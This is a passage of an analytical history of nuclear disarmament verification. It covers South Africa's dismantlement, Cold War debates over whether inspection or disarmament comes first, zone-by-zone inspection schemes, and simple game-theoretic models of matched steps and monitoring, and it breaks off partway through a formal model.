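South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all, and it did so before it let inspectors examine the programme. Early in 1990 it closed the plant that had enriched uranium for the bombs. Over the following months workers took apart six finished bombs and an incomplete seventh, and melted down the uranium. In July 1991 South Africa joined the NPT, which it could do only as a state without nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks compliance with the treaty, began work that November. South Africa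 had to declare its uranium to them but not what it had used it for. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the bombs only in March 1993.

The IAEA then had to establish what had existed. Its team, which included nuclear weapons specialists, visited the former weapons sites and used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much bomb-grade uranium the plant could have made. At first the estimate appeared not to match the amount South Africa had declared, and the inspectors went back through years of records before they judged the two consistent. South Africa had destroyed most of its bomb designs by then, but it had kept its uranium accounts, in which a missing bomb would have appeared as a shortfall. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete or that any part of the weapons programme had survived.

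South Africa's case is good evidence that inspectors can check disarmament after it has happened, but it depended on a government that wanted them to succeed. South Africa offered its records and invited the IAEA to visit any site connected with the programme. If it had shredded its records or locked its doors, the inspectors could not have said whether there had been six bombs or eight.

South Africa also had no neighbour that possessed nuclear weapons or was close to having them, so disarming would not leave a neighbour with a monopoly. By 1990 Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was becoming independent and the Cold War was ending, so the threats that the government had cited for building the bombs were receding. The IAEA, founded in 1957, had been inspecting NPT members since the 1970s, so South Africa did not have to disarm in the hope that someone would later design a system of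 control.

In 1946 the United States could have met part of this standard. Its production records would probably have let inspectors account for its few bombs, if Washington had been willing to share those records. But its Soviet rival already had an atomic programme under way, and no inspectorate operated in either country. Gromyko's draft would not have created one. His 1947 proposals would have, but only after the American bombs were gone. The inspectors would then have needed records of a Soviet programme that Moscow had not declared.

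## The case for matched steps

Whether inspection or disarmament comes first, one side has to take its whole irreversible step in return for a promise. Matched steps break that step into smaller ones, and each side continues only if the other has done its part.

The main argument for dividing inspection and disarmament into matched steps is that as arsenals shrink, the risk from cheating rises and the risk from exposing them to inspectors falls. Inspection should therefore start small, when it is most dangerous to the inspected state and least necessary to the other side, and grow as weapons are eliminated.

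### A ban and controls on the same day

By January 1952 the Soviet Union had its own atomic bomb. On 12 January, the day after the UN General Assembly created a new Disarmament Commission, the Soviet delegation proposed that a ban on atomic weapons and "strict international control" take effect simultaneously. This was a real concession, because in 1947 the Soviet Union had insisted that the ban be in force before states even concluded a convention on control.

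The proposal was also a smaller concession than it sounds. A ban binds governments on the day it takes effect, but on that day an inspectorate may have no staff and may never have visited a plant. The United States would have had to start scrapping bombs at once, while the Soviet Union waited for inspectors to arrive. The proposal also barred the control body from interfering in a state's domestic affairs, and a government could easily have described a search for a secret factory as interference.

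The Western powers preferred to begin with disclosure. In November 1951 the United States, Britain and France proposed the "progressive" disclosure and verification of all armed forces and armaments, including atomic ones, together with balanced reductions. Even gradual disclosure would have disadvantaged the Soviet Union more, since it relied more on secrecy. But after 1952 both sides accepted that inspection and disarmament should overlap, and the Soviet proposals of 10 May 1955 brought their positions still closer.

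### The principles of 1961 and the arms that remain

The McCloy-Zorin joint statement of 20 September 1961 was the closest the United States and the Soviet Union came to agreeing on matched steps. It provided for disarmament in stages with time limits, balanced so that no state gained a military advantage at any point. The parties would move to a new stage only after deciding that they had carried out and verified the previous one. International control would apply throughout, to the extent each stage required.

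McCloy and Zorin could not agree on what each stage required. The United States had wanted the statement to say that inspectors would check retained arms as well as reductions. It dropped that sentence to get an agreement, and McCloy set out the American view in a letter the same day. In his reply, Zorin accepted control over disarmament but refused control over armaments, which showed that the two governments interpreted the statement differently.

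Matched steps depend on inspecting retained arms. In a plan with stages, each side keeps some weapons until the last day. If inspectors may not count them, neither side can tell how far the other has disarmed or judge whether to take its own next step. Zorin's rule against counting retained arms would have caused little trouble if states had disarmed overnight, because they would have kept no arms.

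Arthur Dean, the American representative at the Geneva disarmament talks in 1962, argued that the nature of an obligation determines the kind of control it needs, so only percentage cuts and ceilings would require a count of what remained. Under this rule, the Soviet Union could have avoided most inspection of its retained arms by promising to destroy fixed numbers of weapons, but the United States would have learned nothing from such promises about what was left.

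### Ten per cent a year

In April 1962 the United States turned the principles into a plan, its *Outline of Basic Provisions of a Treaty on General and Complete Disarmament* (1962). In the first stage each side would cut its nuclear delivery vehicles (the missiles and aircraft that carry warheads) and its major conventional arms by 30 per cent over three years, 10 per cent each year. By the end of the second stage each side would have 35 per cent left. Finkelstein calculated that if one side failed to make its cut in any one year, the other would risk a disadvantage of less than 10 per cent, and he thought both sides could tolerate that risk.

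His calculation holds only if someone notices the failure within the year. Suppose each side starts with 1,000 missiles and agrees to cut 100 a year, but only one does. After a year it has 900 to the other's 1,000. If it discovers the cheating only after three years, it has 700, and the gap is three times as large. Small steps limit the damage from cheating only when each side can check one step before it takes the next.

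The outline therefore tied the extent of inspection to both the amount of disarmament under way and the danger a violation would pose. The Soviet Union had asked for the first link. The second reflected American worries, since halting production of bomb material involves little disarmament but needs intrusive checks from the start.

Equal percentages would also have kept the existing ratio of forces, which suited whichever side was ahead in a given weapon. The United States would have given up more nuclear delivery vehicles and the Soviet Union more conventional arms. The Soviet Union countered with a proposal to eliminate every nuclear delivery vehicle in the first stage. This would have replaced small steps with a single large one for the most important weapons, and the inspectors would have had to be fully effective almost at once.

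American planners also had to decide how much inspection to ask for at the beginning. Finkelstein set out the arguments for starting with light inspection and for starting with strict inspection. Governments would accept light inspection more easily, and experience might make stricter checks tolerable later. But strict checks would be necessary some day, and a government that accepted them early would show that it was serious. He leaned towards a light start, partly because demands for perfect inspection might prevent any agreement. The Senate, however, was likely to want more reassurance than the military balance required.

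### Opening a country zone by zone

The outline addressed the dispute over retained arms by letting inspectors examine them in only part of a country at a time. The idea came from Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor. In March 1961, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sohn Discusses Arms Control*, he suggested that states disarm by territory instead of by type of weapon. Each country would spread its arms equally over ten areas and then disarm the areas one by one.

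Sohn's scheme gives inspection and disarmament a common unit, area, which the two slogans lacked. A country that has opened and disarmed one area in ten has done a tenth of each. Inspectors mostly see places from which the weapons have been removed, so what they learn there is of less use to an attacker. The country divides its own territory, but its rival can choose which areas to open, so the country has little reason to divide it unfairly.

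In the American version, inspectors would watch all destruction wherever it took place, and the zones would apply only to the search for arms above the permitted level. Each party would divide its territory into zones and declare the total forces in each. The other side would then choose a zone, the inspected state would say exactly where its forces in that zone were, and inspectors would compare the declaration with what they found. By the end of the last stage, they would have covered the whole country. Unlike Sohn's plan, this version would have let inspectors see weapons still in service.

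Suppose a country has ten zones, declares 100 missiles in each, and has another 50 that it doesn't declare. If it spreads the 50 evenly, each zone contains five undeclared missiles, and inspectors will discover the violation in the first zone they visit, assuming they find everything there. A careful cheat would put all 50 in one zone and hope that inspectors don't visit it. The table gives the chance that inspectors who choose zones at random have found hidden missiles.

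| Zones inspected | Missiles hidden in one zone | Hidden in two zones | Hidden in five zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 30% | 53% | 92% |
| 6 | 60% | 87% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After inspections of three zones, the cheat still has a 70 per cent chance of being undiscovered, so the deterrent is weak. But if the country has also cut its declared missiles by 30 per cent, 50 hidden ones add only 7 per cent to the 700 that remain. By the time such a stock could change the balance, inspectors would have seen most of the country. The inspected state has kept seven-tenths of its territory closed while its rival still has most of its weapons.

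The example doesn't account for weapons being moved. Once the other side has named a zone, the inspected state could drive mobile missiles out of it overnight, so the scheme would need guards or sensors along the boundaries. Finkelstein also noted that the outline did not require the zones to be chosen at random. Governments with good intelligence would try to steer inspectors to the zones that interested them most. That would improve the odds of catching a cheat, but it would also let a rival look first at the places it most wanted to attack.

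### Why smaller arsenals need better inspection

Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advised the White House on science, gave the military reasoning for matched steps in "Arms Control," a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He started from the premise that nobody could measure the existing nuclear stockpiles. Inspectors who relied on physical evidence of past production might miss between 50 and 500 large weapons. A country that scrapped everything could therefore face a rival with hundreds of bombs.

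Wiesner proposed that each side keep a force too large and too well protected for hidden weapons to destroy. Inspectors would then need to detect only cheating on a scale that threatened this force. For example, if one side had 200 missiles in hardened underground sites, an attacker would need about 1,000 missiles, five for each target, to have a 90 per cent chance of leaving no more than ten. An attacker allowed 200 missiles would have to build the other 800 in secret, and Wiesner thought even a modest inspection effort would detect them. At the same five-to-one ratio, an attacker would need fewer hidden missiles to destroy a smaller force, so inspectors would have to detect smaller violations.

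| Missiles each side may keep | Missiles needed to attack them | Missiles the attacker would have to hide |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 100 | 500 | 400 |
| 50 | 250 | 200 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 |

If each side keeps 200 missiles, inspectors can overlook several hundred without disaster, but if each side keeps ten, they cannot overlook 40. Wiesner's lowest estimate of the number of bombs inspectors might miss was higher than that.

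Wiesner also pointed out that inspectors need to find only one hidden missile to prove a violation. Suppose a search has a 10 per cent chance of finding any particular missile. If a state has hidden 50, the chance that inspectors find at least one is over 99 per cent, but if it has hidden five, the chance is only 41 per cent. The search would therefore probably miss a small secret force, which becomes dangerous near the end of disarmament.

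These figures depend heavily on missile accuracy, which Wiesner warned was hard to know and likely to change. His example implies that each missile has roughly an even chance of destroying its target. If engineers halved the typical miss distance, two missiles would do better than five had done before, and the attacker would need to hide only 200 instead of 800. Inspection that was adequate when the parties signed could then become inadequate without anyone cheating. Wiesner wanted the agreement to ban effective missile defences for a similar reason, since they would let an attacker withstand weak retaliation.

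His plan began with a preparatory period, in which governments would settle numbers and timetables. Over perhaps the next three years, they would cut their forces to a few hundred missiles or fewer as inspection expanded. At first they could put surplus weapons in depots under international supervision instead of destroying them, and each state would get its weapons back if the agreement failed. They could destroy the weapons once they trusted one another more.

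### Gromyko's few missiles

In September 1962 the Soviet Union accepted part of this reasoning. Its draft treaty had called for eliminating all nuclear delivery vehicles in the first stage. Gromyko, by then foreign minister, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each keep a strictly limited number of intercontinental missiles, along with some anti-missile and anti-aircraft missiles, on their own territory until the end of the second stage. If one side had hidden a few missiles, the other could still retaliate.

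The proposal moved the Soviet position a long way towards Wiesner's, but it did not specify how many missiles would be retained. By the arithmetic above, inspection could have been quite poor with 200 missiles but would have had to be very good with ten. Cutting quickly to a small force would also have given inspectors less time to become effective than the American timetable did. The anti-missile missiles would have weakened the retaliation that the retained force was meant to guarantee.

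The proposal also depended on a count of retained arms, which Zorin had refused a year earlier. But at this stage a count would have covered only a few sites, and few weapons that could attack them would have remained. The Soviet Union would have risked much less by admitting inspectors then than at the beginning.

### Restraint without a treaty

Matched steps do not always need a written agreement. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist writing in the same issue of Daedalus, thought arms control might often consist of one side doing something, or refraining from it, and continuing only as long as the other did the same. His main example was the unsigned halt in nuclear tests that began in 1958. Each government expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. Schelling thought this expectation of a response in kind was the main sanction behind any arms agreement, signed or not.

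On this account, each party needs to understand what the other is doing and what the other would count as a fair response. If the United States had quietly built fewer bombers in the hope that Moscow would follow, Soviet officials might have taken it for a budget decision. The parties do not need to trust each other, however. Schelling compared them to old despots who exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass while hating each other.

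Schelling expected informal limits to be simple and all-or-nothing. A halt to all tests is easy to recognise, whereas a halt to tests above a certain size invites argument about whether a given explosion was over the limit. Gradual disarmament is harder to arrange informally because its steps are matters of degree. A rival cannot easily see a 10 per cent cut from outside or be sure what would match it. Small cuts to an arsenal therefore probably need a written agreement and people to count the weapons, even if a complete halt to some activity does not.

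He also argued against making the steps too small, because any single measure is likely to favour one side. In a large package the biases tend to cancel out, but a narrow measure may help one side so plainly that the other refuses it. Wiesner hoped an agreed goal and a timetable would solve this problem, because governments can accept an unbalanced step as long as they expect the whole plan to go ahead.

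### A model of small steps

A simple model shows what dividing an exchange into steps achieves. Suppose that A gives up weapons and B admits inspectors. Each side loses 1 unit from its own concession and gains 1.5 from the other's, so each is 0.5 better off if both keep their word. The units are arbitrary and the numbers are invented.

In a single exchange, A disarms first, losing 1 while B gains 1.5. B now has everything it wanted from the deal and would lose 1 by keeping its own promise. It will keep the promise only if continued good relations with A are worth at least 1 to it, perhaps because it wants trade or wants to avoid a new arms race. If good relations are worth 0.8, B will break its promise. A can see this in advance and will not disarm, so both lose a deal that would have benefited them.

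A and B can instead divide the exchange into ten equal steps. In each step A gives up 0.1, B receives 0.15, and B then gives up 0.1. If B ever fails to do its part, A stops, so A never has more than 0.1 at stake. At the last step B is again tempted to give nothing back, but this would save it only 0.1, so it will do its part as long as good relations are worth at least 0.1. At earlier steps it has an additional reason to do so, because it would otherwise lose the remaining steps, each of which brings it a net gain of 0.05. At the first step, these future gains are worth 0.45. The deal that failed when good relations were worth 0.8 now succeeds, and it would succeed even if they were worth only 0.1.

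Dividing the exchange reduces the need for good relations but does not remove it. If good relations are worth nothing to B, and both sides know that step ten is the last, B will not pay at that step. A will therefore not disarm at step ten, which makes step nine the last one, and B will not pay then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so the exchange never starts. Using a hundred steps would lower the value B must place on good relations to 0.01, but the exchange would take longer, leaving more time for governments to change.

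Unequal steps can do better than equal ones. If the first step covers about a third of the exchange and each later step is two-thirds the size of the one before, a ten-step exchange works as long as good relations are worth at least about 0.01. The large steps come while B still has much to gain by continuing, so only a small step remains when B has nothing more to gain. This assumes that A knows how B values the relationship. If A is unsure, a small first step is a way to find out at little risk.

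The model also assumes that A sees at once whether B has done its part. If A needs three steps to discover that B has stopped, it could lose 0.3 instead of 0.1. The protection that small steps give A therefore depends on how quickly inspection detects a missed step, as in the American plan for yearly cuts.

### Where small steps fail

Some concessions cannot be divided evenly over ten steps. Suppose B has to give A a list of its secret sites, and the list accounts for 0.55 of B's total loss of 1. Nine later visits by inspectors account for 0.05 each. If B hands over the list in the first step, A gains 0.825 in return for weapons worth 0.1 to it. The other nine steps would bring A 0.675 in return for weapons worth 0.9 to it, so A would do better to stop after the first step unless good relations were worth at least 0.225 to it. This example illustrates Gromyko's objection to the American plan.

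B could instead keep the list until the end. A would then have given up all its weapons, and B would lose 0.55 by handing over the list and gain nothing further. The list makes the exchange harder whenever it comes, and the negotiators can only choose which side is tempted to stop. They could pair the list with an equally large cut in weapons, but that would be close to the single exchange that small steps were supposed to replace. Negotiators with North Korea and Iran later faced similarly unequal steps.

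Sohn's zones can divide such a list because each zone reveals only the sites within it, but some information cannot be divided by zone. A country that discloses how it enriches uranium, for example, has disclosed it for every plant it owns. The Acheson-Lilienthal board could divide the American atomic secrets into only four portions, and the most sensitive, bomb design, could not usefully be divided further.

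Disclosures also cannot be taken back, which makes Wiesner's depots less fair than they look. Suppose the process collapses after five of the ten equal steps. If A's surplus weapons are in a depot, A takes them back and has lost almost nothing. B has lost 0.5 through its disclosures and cannot recover any of it, because A still knows where half of B's sites are. Depots reassure the leading side by making its concession reversible, but that reversibility also means the lagging side gets less in return. Destroying the weapons at each step would be fairer to B, although A would then have to rebuild if B turned out to have cheated.

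The last weapons cause the other failure. The model works best when the final steps are small, but in disarmament they are the largest. Going from 1,000 missiles to 900 changes little, but going from 100 to none removes a country's ability to retaliate. Suppose A loses 0.5 instead of 0.1 by giving up the last tenth of its arsenal, and still gains 0.15 from the last portion of inspection. A will take that step only if good relations are worth at least 0.35 to it. Schelling doubted that states would feel safer if each thought of itself as "nearly naked", because a small advantage from cheating or a new invention would then matter so much. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention also had to decide how much of a stockpile a state could leave until last.

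A process of matched steps is therefore likely to slow down or stop while each side still has some weapons. Wiesner accepted this. He thought states would give up their last missiles only if international tensions had greatly eased or if an international force, under an adequate system of law, could protect them. Western governments wanted such a force in place before national armies disappeared, and the Soviet Union objected to it. Wiesner liked the idea of smaller countries providing the troops. He mentioned a suggestion that France might join them and supply nuclear weapons, so that the force could still deter cheating.

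## Was the order of steps the real obstacle?

The model of small steps assumed that both sides would gain from completing the exchange, but sceptics doubt that this was true of the real talks. If a government wants to keep its weapons or its secrecy whatever the terms, no order of steps will satisfy it, and arguing about order is a convenient way to avoid agreeing. SIPRI wrote that it had never been clear how far American and Soviet concerns about verification reflected a wish for lasting agreements, and how far they were a way to prolong the talks.

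The end of the atomic talks in 1946 and the disarmament talks of spring 1955 allow a partial check on this view. Private messages from both governments survive for 1946, and minutes of American policy meetings survive for 1955.

### Ten votes to none

On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report that followed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) wrote in the New York Herald Tribune article *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the veto over punishments was the only major difference left.

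Gromyko accepted that inspection bodies should take decisions by majority, so the veto would not apply to their daily work. But he also asked the commission to prepare a convention banning atomic weapons without delay, while the majority wanted the ban inside a single treaty on control. The two sides still disagreed about the order of steps as well as about punishment. The majority now proposed that the commission itself should decide when each stage was complete, a question Baruch's speech had left open. Gromyko had little reason to welcome this, since he could see from the vote how the commission would divide.

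The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan got no further.

### Inspection as an answer to critics

Soviet leaders had added inspection to their position only that autumn. In October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 7 November the foreign minister, Molotov, told Stalin in *Cable No. 198* (1946) that American officials and newspapers were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. He suggested adding a point that called for permanent control and special inspection bodies under the Security Council.

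Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2030*, agreed two days later. He thought it might be even better to attach the American inspection proposal to the Soviet one and call the combined proposal Russian-American.

Neither man discussed where inspectors would go or when they would start. Molotov remarked only that Moscow would have to submit something more specific if the point passed. He gave bad publicity as the reason for the change, which fits the sceptical view well.

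Another part of Stalin's reply fits less well. He wrote that control of a ban on atomic weapons "can and should be constant", whereas control of other arms reductions should end once inspectors had confirmed the cuts, because it was then "not to our advantage". This is close to the position Zorin took in public in 1961. Stalin was writing in a secret cable to his foreign minister, with no audience to impress, so the Soviet objection to counting retained arms was probably sincere, whatever Moscow thought about an atomic agreement.

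### Would either side have given up the bomb?

Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, five months before the UN created its Atomic Energy Commission. This is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems, because a government that hoped for an agreement but doubted it would get one would also have pursued the bomb. The United States also kept making bomb material during the talks.

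According to the Wilson Center, Gromyko said forty years later that he was sure Stalin would have gone on to build a Soviet bomb whatever happened in the talks, and that Stalin had not expected Truman to give up American atomic weapons either. This leaves Stalin's motive unclear. He may have wanted the bomb whatever the Americans did, or he may have wanted it because he expected them to keep theirs. In the second case the order of steps did matter, because the American plan required him to rely on a promise he did not believe. Gromyko was also judging from memory what Stalin would have done in a situation that never arose.

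Still, his recollection agrees with the rest of the Soviet record. Moscow added inspectors to its proposals in 1946 and 1947 but kept demanding that a ban come first. A draft directive of November 1948, in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, still described production quotas as useless without a prohibition. Moscow's concessions were on inspection, the point that had drawn criticism, and they would not have constrained the Soviet programme until the American bombs were gone.

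American good faith is just as hard to establish. On 26 June 1946 Smith, the ambassador in Moscow, proposed in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1946) that Washington offer to discuss control of all weapons, provided the talks led to unhampered inspection. He would welcome Soviet acceptance, and he thought a refusal would expose Moscow's pretensions. But he wanted Washington to make the offer only if it could do so sincerely, and he admitted that he could not judge how the American public would react. Leahy and Turner had shown little interest in a date for giving up the bombs. Because Moscow never admitted inspectors, Truman never had to decide whether control was good enough for the United States to disarm.

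The 1946 talks therefore cannot settle the matter. Neither side met the other's condition, so neither had to show what it would do next.

### The Soviet offer of 10 May 1955

In 1955 the Soviet Union did shift its position in closed talks with the United States, Britain, France and Canada, held in a subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission. According to *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), Moscow first dropped its demand for an unconditional nuclear ban in September 1954, returned to it in February 1955 and abandoned it again in March.

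On 8 March the Western governments proposed a plan in which no stage could begin until the control body had reported that it could enforce that stage. The Soviet delegation answered with its own plan, then replaced it on 10 May with a much more accommodating one.

| Issue | Western position | Soviet position, March | Soviet position, 10 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of armies | Ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 for Britain and France | A cut of one-third for all five | Western ceilings |
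| Nuclear ban | Late in the process | Start of the second stage | Western timing |
| Control body | One, with growing powers | A temporary one, then a permanent one | One, with growing powers |
| Start of control | Before each stage | At the same time as each stage | Unchanged, but with control posts in the first stage |
| Move to the next stage | When the control body reports | After a fixed 6 to 12 months | After a fixed year |
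| Access | Whatever inspectors need | Places the treaty specifies | Unchanged |

The control posts would have stood at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields. Inspectors there could have given warning of an army gathering for a surprise attack, but they would have seen nothing of the nuclear industry. The Soviet government said that governments distrusted each other too much to open factories basic to their security. It conceded far more on the size and timing of disarmament than on the order of inspection, where it only partly met the Western condition.

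Western delegates were still delighted. Jules Moch of France said the Soviet proposal looked too good to be true. The American delegate, James Wadsworth, said he was pleased that Moscow had largely accepted Western ideas, but he thought its inspection proposals still fell short of the minimum for safety.

Eight days after the offer, the Western majority adjourned the talks until after a summit in Geneva, over Soviet protests. The subcommittee met briefly on 1 June, and the Soviet delegate, Arkady Sobolev, asked for a debate on the May proposals five days later. The others declined and adjourned indefinitely, according to the press report *U.N. Sub-Committee On Arms* (Papers Past). At Geneva in July, President Eisenhower proposed mutual aerial inspection, known as Open Skies, and the Western leaders did not mention the positions their delegates had defended that spring. On 6 September the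 United States placed a "reservation" on all its pre-summit disarmament positions.

SIPRI treated this as a withdrawal and wrote that the negotiations never resumed. The subcommittee did meet again from 29 August, and in 1956 and 1957, but the United States no longer supported the plan that the Soviet Union had moved towards.

### Why the United States withdrew

The sceptical explanation is that Washington did not want to disarm. According to *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* (1955), the Defense Department held that no disarmament would serve American security for the foreseeable future. Its officials argued that the United States would keep an agreement more faithfully than the Soviet Union and would lose its ability to switch industry quickly to arms production. In December Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, told Secretary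 of State Dulles that his group had also concluded that substantial disarmament was against the American interest. Dulles (1955), in *Memorandum of a Conversation Between the Secretary of State*, replied that the government could not go on much longer "pretending that we were for reduction of armament".

Officials also had a technical reason, which was that nobody could account fully for the nuclear material governments had already produced, so inspectors could not prove that a state had given up its last bomb. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower told his advisers in February that he would accept nuclear abolition "right this minute" if a foolproof system existed, but had become convinced that none did. The American delegation told the subcommittee in March that past production raised doubts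 about any guarantee, according to a government chronology held by ICAAD, a human rights group. The Soviet Union similarly admitted on 10 May that secret bomb factories could escape international control.

Those dates show that Washington was already losing faith in nuclear abolition before the Soviet offer arrived. On 26 May Stassen proposed that the United States stop seeking abolition, and Eisenhower largely agreed that a ban offered little safety, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). The Americans therefore did not change their minds simply because they had got what they asked for. But the timing is awkward for them too, because they had co-sponsored a plan for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons on 8 March, less than a month after their president had said that nobody could verify it.

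The possibility of hidden stocks explains why the United States gave up on eliminating nuclear weapons, but not why it put a reservation on the limits for armies, which are much harder to hide. The Defense Department's fear that the Soviet Union could rearm faster would explain both. If that fear was the reason, better inspection would have helped only a little, because reports of Soviet rearmament would not have sped up American factories.

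Some of the blame may belong to the Soviet offer. It called for closing all overseas bases by 1957 and left punishment to the Security Council, where the veto applied. Moscow made the offer on the day the West issued its invitation to the summit, and Clemens and Griffiths suggest that it may have been meant to improve the atmosphere. A year later, a Western delegate quoted in United Nations (1956) complained that Moscow had dropped the link between nuclear and conventional disarmament and still had not met the West on control. But by then the United States had put its own positions in doubt, so the Soviet retreat is weak evidence of what Moscow would have done in May 1955.

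Poor organisation may also have played a part. Stassen's review was only beginning when the offer came, and Washington had no settled policy for answering it. In *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*, the American ambassador wrote to Stassen that the reservation was clumsy and damaging and asked for authority to lift it. There were also signs of continuing American interest in an agreement. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, written later by the National Security Council's executive secretary, records that in June the Council decided the United States should "actively seek" an international system for reducing arms. In 1957 Stassen told the Soviet delegation, in *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation*, that he had authority to negotiate a partial first step.

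The evidence suggests that by the end of 1955 American officials mainly objected to substantial disarmament itself, under any inspection system they could foresee. Their reasons were mostly sincere fears about security, which would have remained even if the Soviet Union had fully accepted the Western order of steps.

### Proposals made to be refused

Governments sometimes propose terms they expect the other side to reject, so that it takes the blame. SIPRI reports that one historian called this "onus-shifting". Soviet calls for general and complete disarmament could be counted on to be rejected, and SIPRI thought many American demands for inspection were of the same kind.

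At the January 1955 meeting Gerard Smith, a State Department official, asked whether the government agreed with the Defense Department paper's suggestion to make the American plan "most unacceptable to the Soviet Union". The Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, said he would not accept that approach, and Dulles insisted on a sincere effort. Smith later led the American delegation in the strategic arms talks of 1969 to 1972. He wrote that President Nixon told him to "raise the flag of on-site inspection" if Moscow proposed a ban on missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the condition had little or no chance of acceptance.

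Both orders suit this tactic. A government that insists on inspection first can offer to abolish its weapons without risk, because the offer takes effect only after someone finds the inspection adequate. A government that insists on disarmament first can also offer unlimited inspection without risk, because its rival has to disarm before any inspector arrives.

A proposal can also be both sincere and useful for shifting blame. At the January meeting, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan under which the United States would make no nuclear cuts until inspectors had verified extensive disclosures. He pointed out that a refusal would put the blame on Moscow, and that acceptance would test Soviet intentions before the United States gave anything up. The text served both purposes, so nobody could have worked out his motive from reading it.

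### Telling a pretext from a dispute

A government's response when the other side meets its condition is better evidence of whether it cares about order than the condition itself. If it does care, it should proceed, or at least say what is still missing. In May 1955 the Western governments could have asked for control bodies to start work earlier, for wider access and for a longer timetable. At the summit the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, dropped the timetable and the demand about bases without being asked, though he added a limit on smaller armies that was aimed at West Germany. The United States made no counter-offer on its spring plan. That is the strongest evidence in the episode for the sceptical view, although the Soviet Union had met only part of the Western condition.

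Dropping a condition is not suspicious in itself. In 1987 the United States dropped some of its inspection demands after Moscow had accepted them, but it still signed the INF Treaty. In 1955, by contrast, it gave up the goal that inspection was supposed to serve.

Another test is whether anyone could meet the condition. Baruch's undefined "effective" control fails it, as does Gromyko's promise of a later convention on inspection. A government that names a number of inspectors, a list of sites and a date gives its rival definite terms to accept. By this standard, Stassen's group was doing serious work in late 1955, when it estimated that an inspection system might need 20,000 to 30,000 ground observers. But even a precise condition can be too demanding to meet, and Lodge, who found the figure far higher than he had expected, warned that a more modest one would be easier to negotiate.

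Private papers are the most direct evidence of motive, but they usually become public decades too late to help a negotiator. A government that suspects a pretext can instead accept its rival's condition and see what happens. It gives up little by accepting on paper, and the rival must then either agree or find a new excuse. The Soviet Union learned something like this about the United States in 1955 without admitting any inspectors. The test requires a large concession only if the rival insists on seeing the sites before it will show whether it was sincere.

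## Does inspection expose the inspected state?

The lagging side's case against inspection first depends on the claim that an adversary can use what inspectors learn against the state they inspect. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model around that claim to explain why states spend so much on arms when agreements to limit them would leave everyone richer. The usual answer is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman found this incomplete because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect it, yet states often refuse.

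They argue that monitoring must meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, it must reveal enough that cheating is not worthwhile. Under the security requirement, it must not reveal so much that the monitoring side would do better to attack or build up its own arms than to keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

### The condition without inspectors

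In the model, side A monitors and side B could build new weapons. In each period, A proposes how to divide something worth 1, such as disputed territory or influence. B can accept its share and then secretly invest in arms. A can take a costly action at any time, such as starting a war or an arms race. In a deal, A offers B a larger share, and the deal ends if A catches B arming.

Without inspectors, A has to rely on spies, intercepted messages and satellites. In slightly simplified notation, a deal is then possible if and only if

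δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − b) − k

The values in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a payoff in the next period counts compared with the same payoff now | 0.9 |
| λ | The chance that one period of secret investment gives B the new weapons | 0.2 |
| k | What that investment costs B | 0.18 |
| τ | The chance that A detects an investment that has not yet produced weapons | 0.3 |
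| N | B's payoff from a conflict once it has the weapons | 5.5 |
| a and b | What A and B each get if the deal ends | 6.5 and 3 |
| S | What a deal adds for the two sides together, 1/(1 − δ) − a − b | 0.5 |

The term 1/(1 − δ) is the combined value of all present and future periods, which is 10 here. Without a deal the two sides get only 9.5, because A would respond to B's arming with an arms race that wastes 0.5.

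The right side of the inequality is B's temptation to cheat, which is the discounted chance of getting the weapons times what they would add to B's payoff, minus the cost of trying. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating. B would lose its reward if the weapons appeared, which happens with probability λ, or if the attempt failed and A detected it.

With these numbers the temptation is 0.27 and the expected loss is 0.198, so B would cheat. A knows this and offers no deal. The expected loss reaches 0.27 only if A's chance of detection rises from 30 to 50 per cent.

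### The condition with inspectors

Inspectors can raise the chance of detection, but A may also do better in a conflict after they have visited. Call A's payoff from starting a conflict while B is open x. The condition above still applies, with the higher τ. If x is more than the 6.5 that A would get without a deal, a becomes x and b becomes what B would get in that conflict. The deal must also satisfy

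1 + δx − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)c] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

where c is what B gets if there is no deal at all, which is 3 here. The leading 1 is the value of the present period, since neither side's betrayal pays off until the next.

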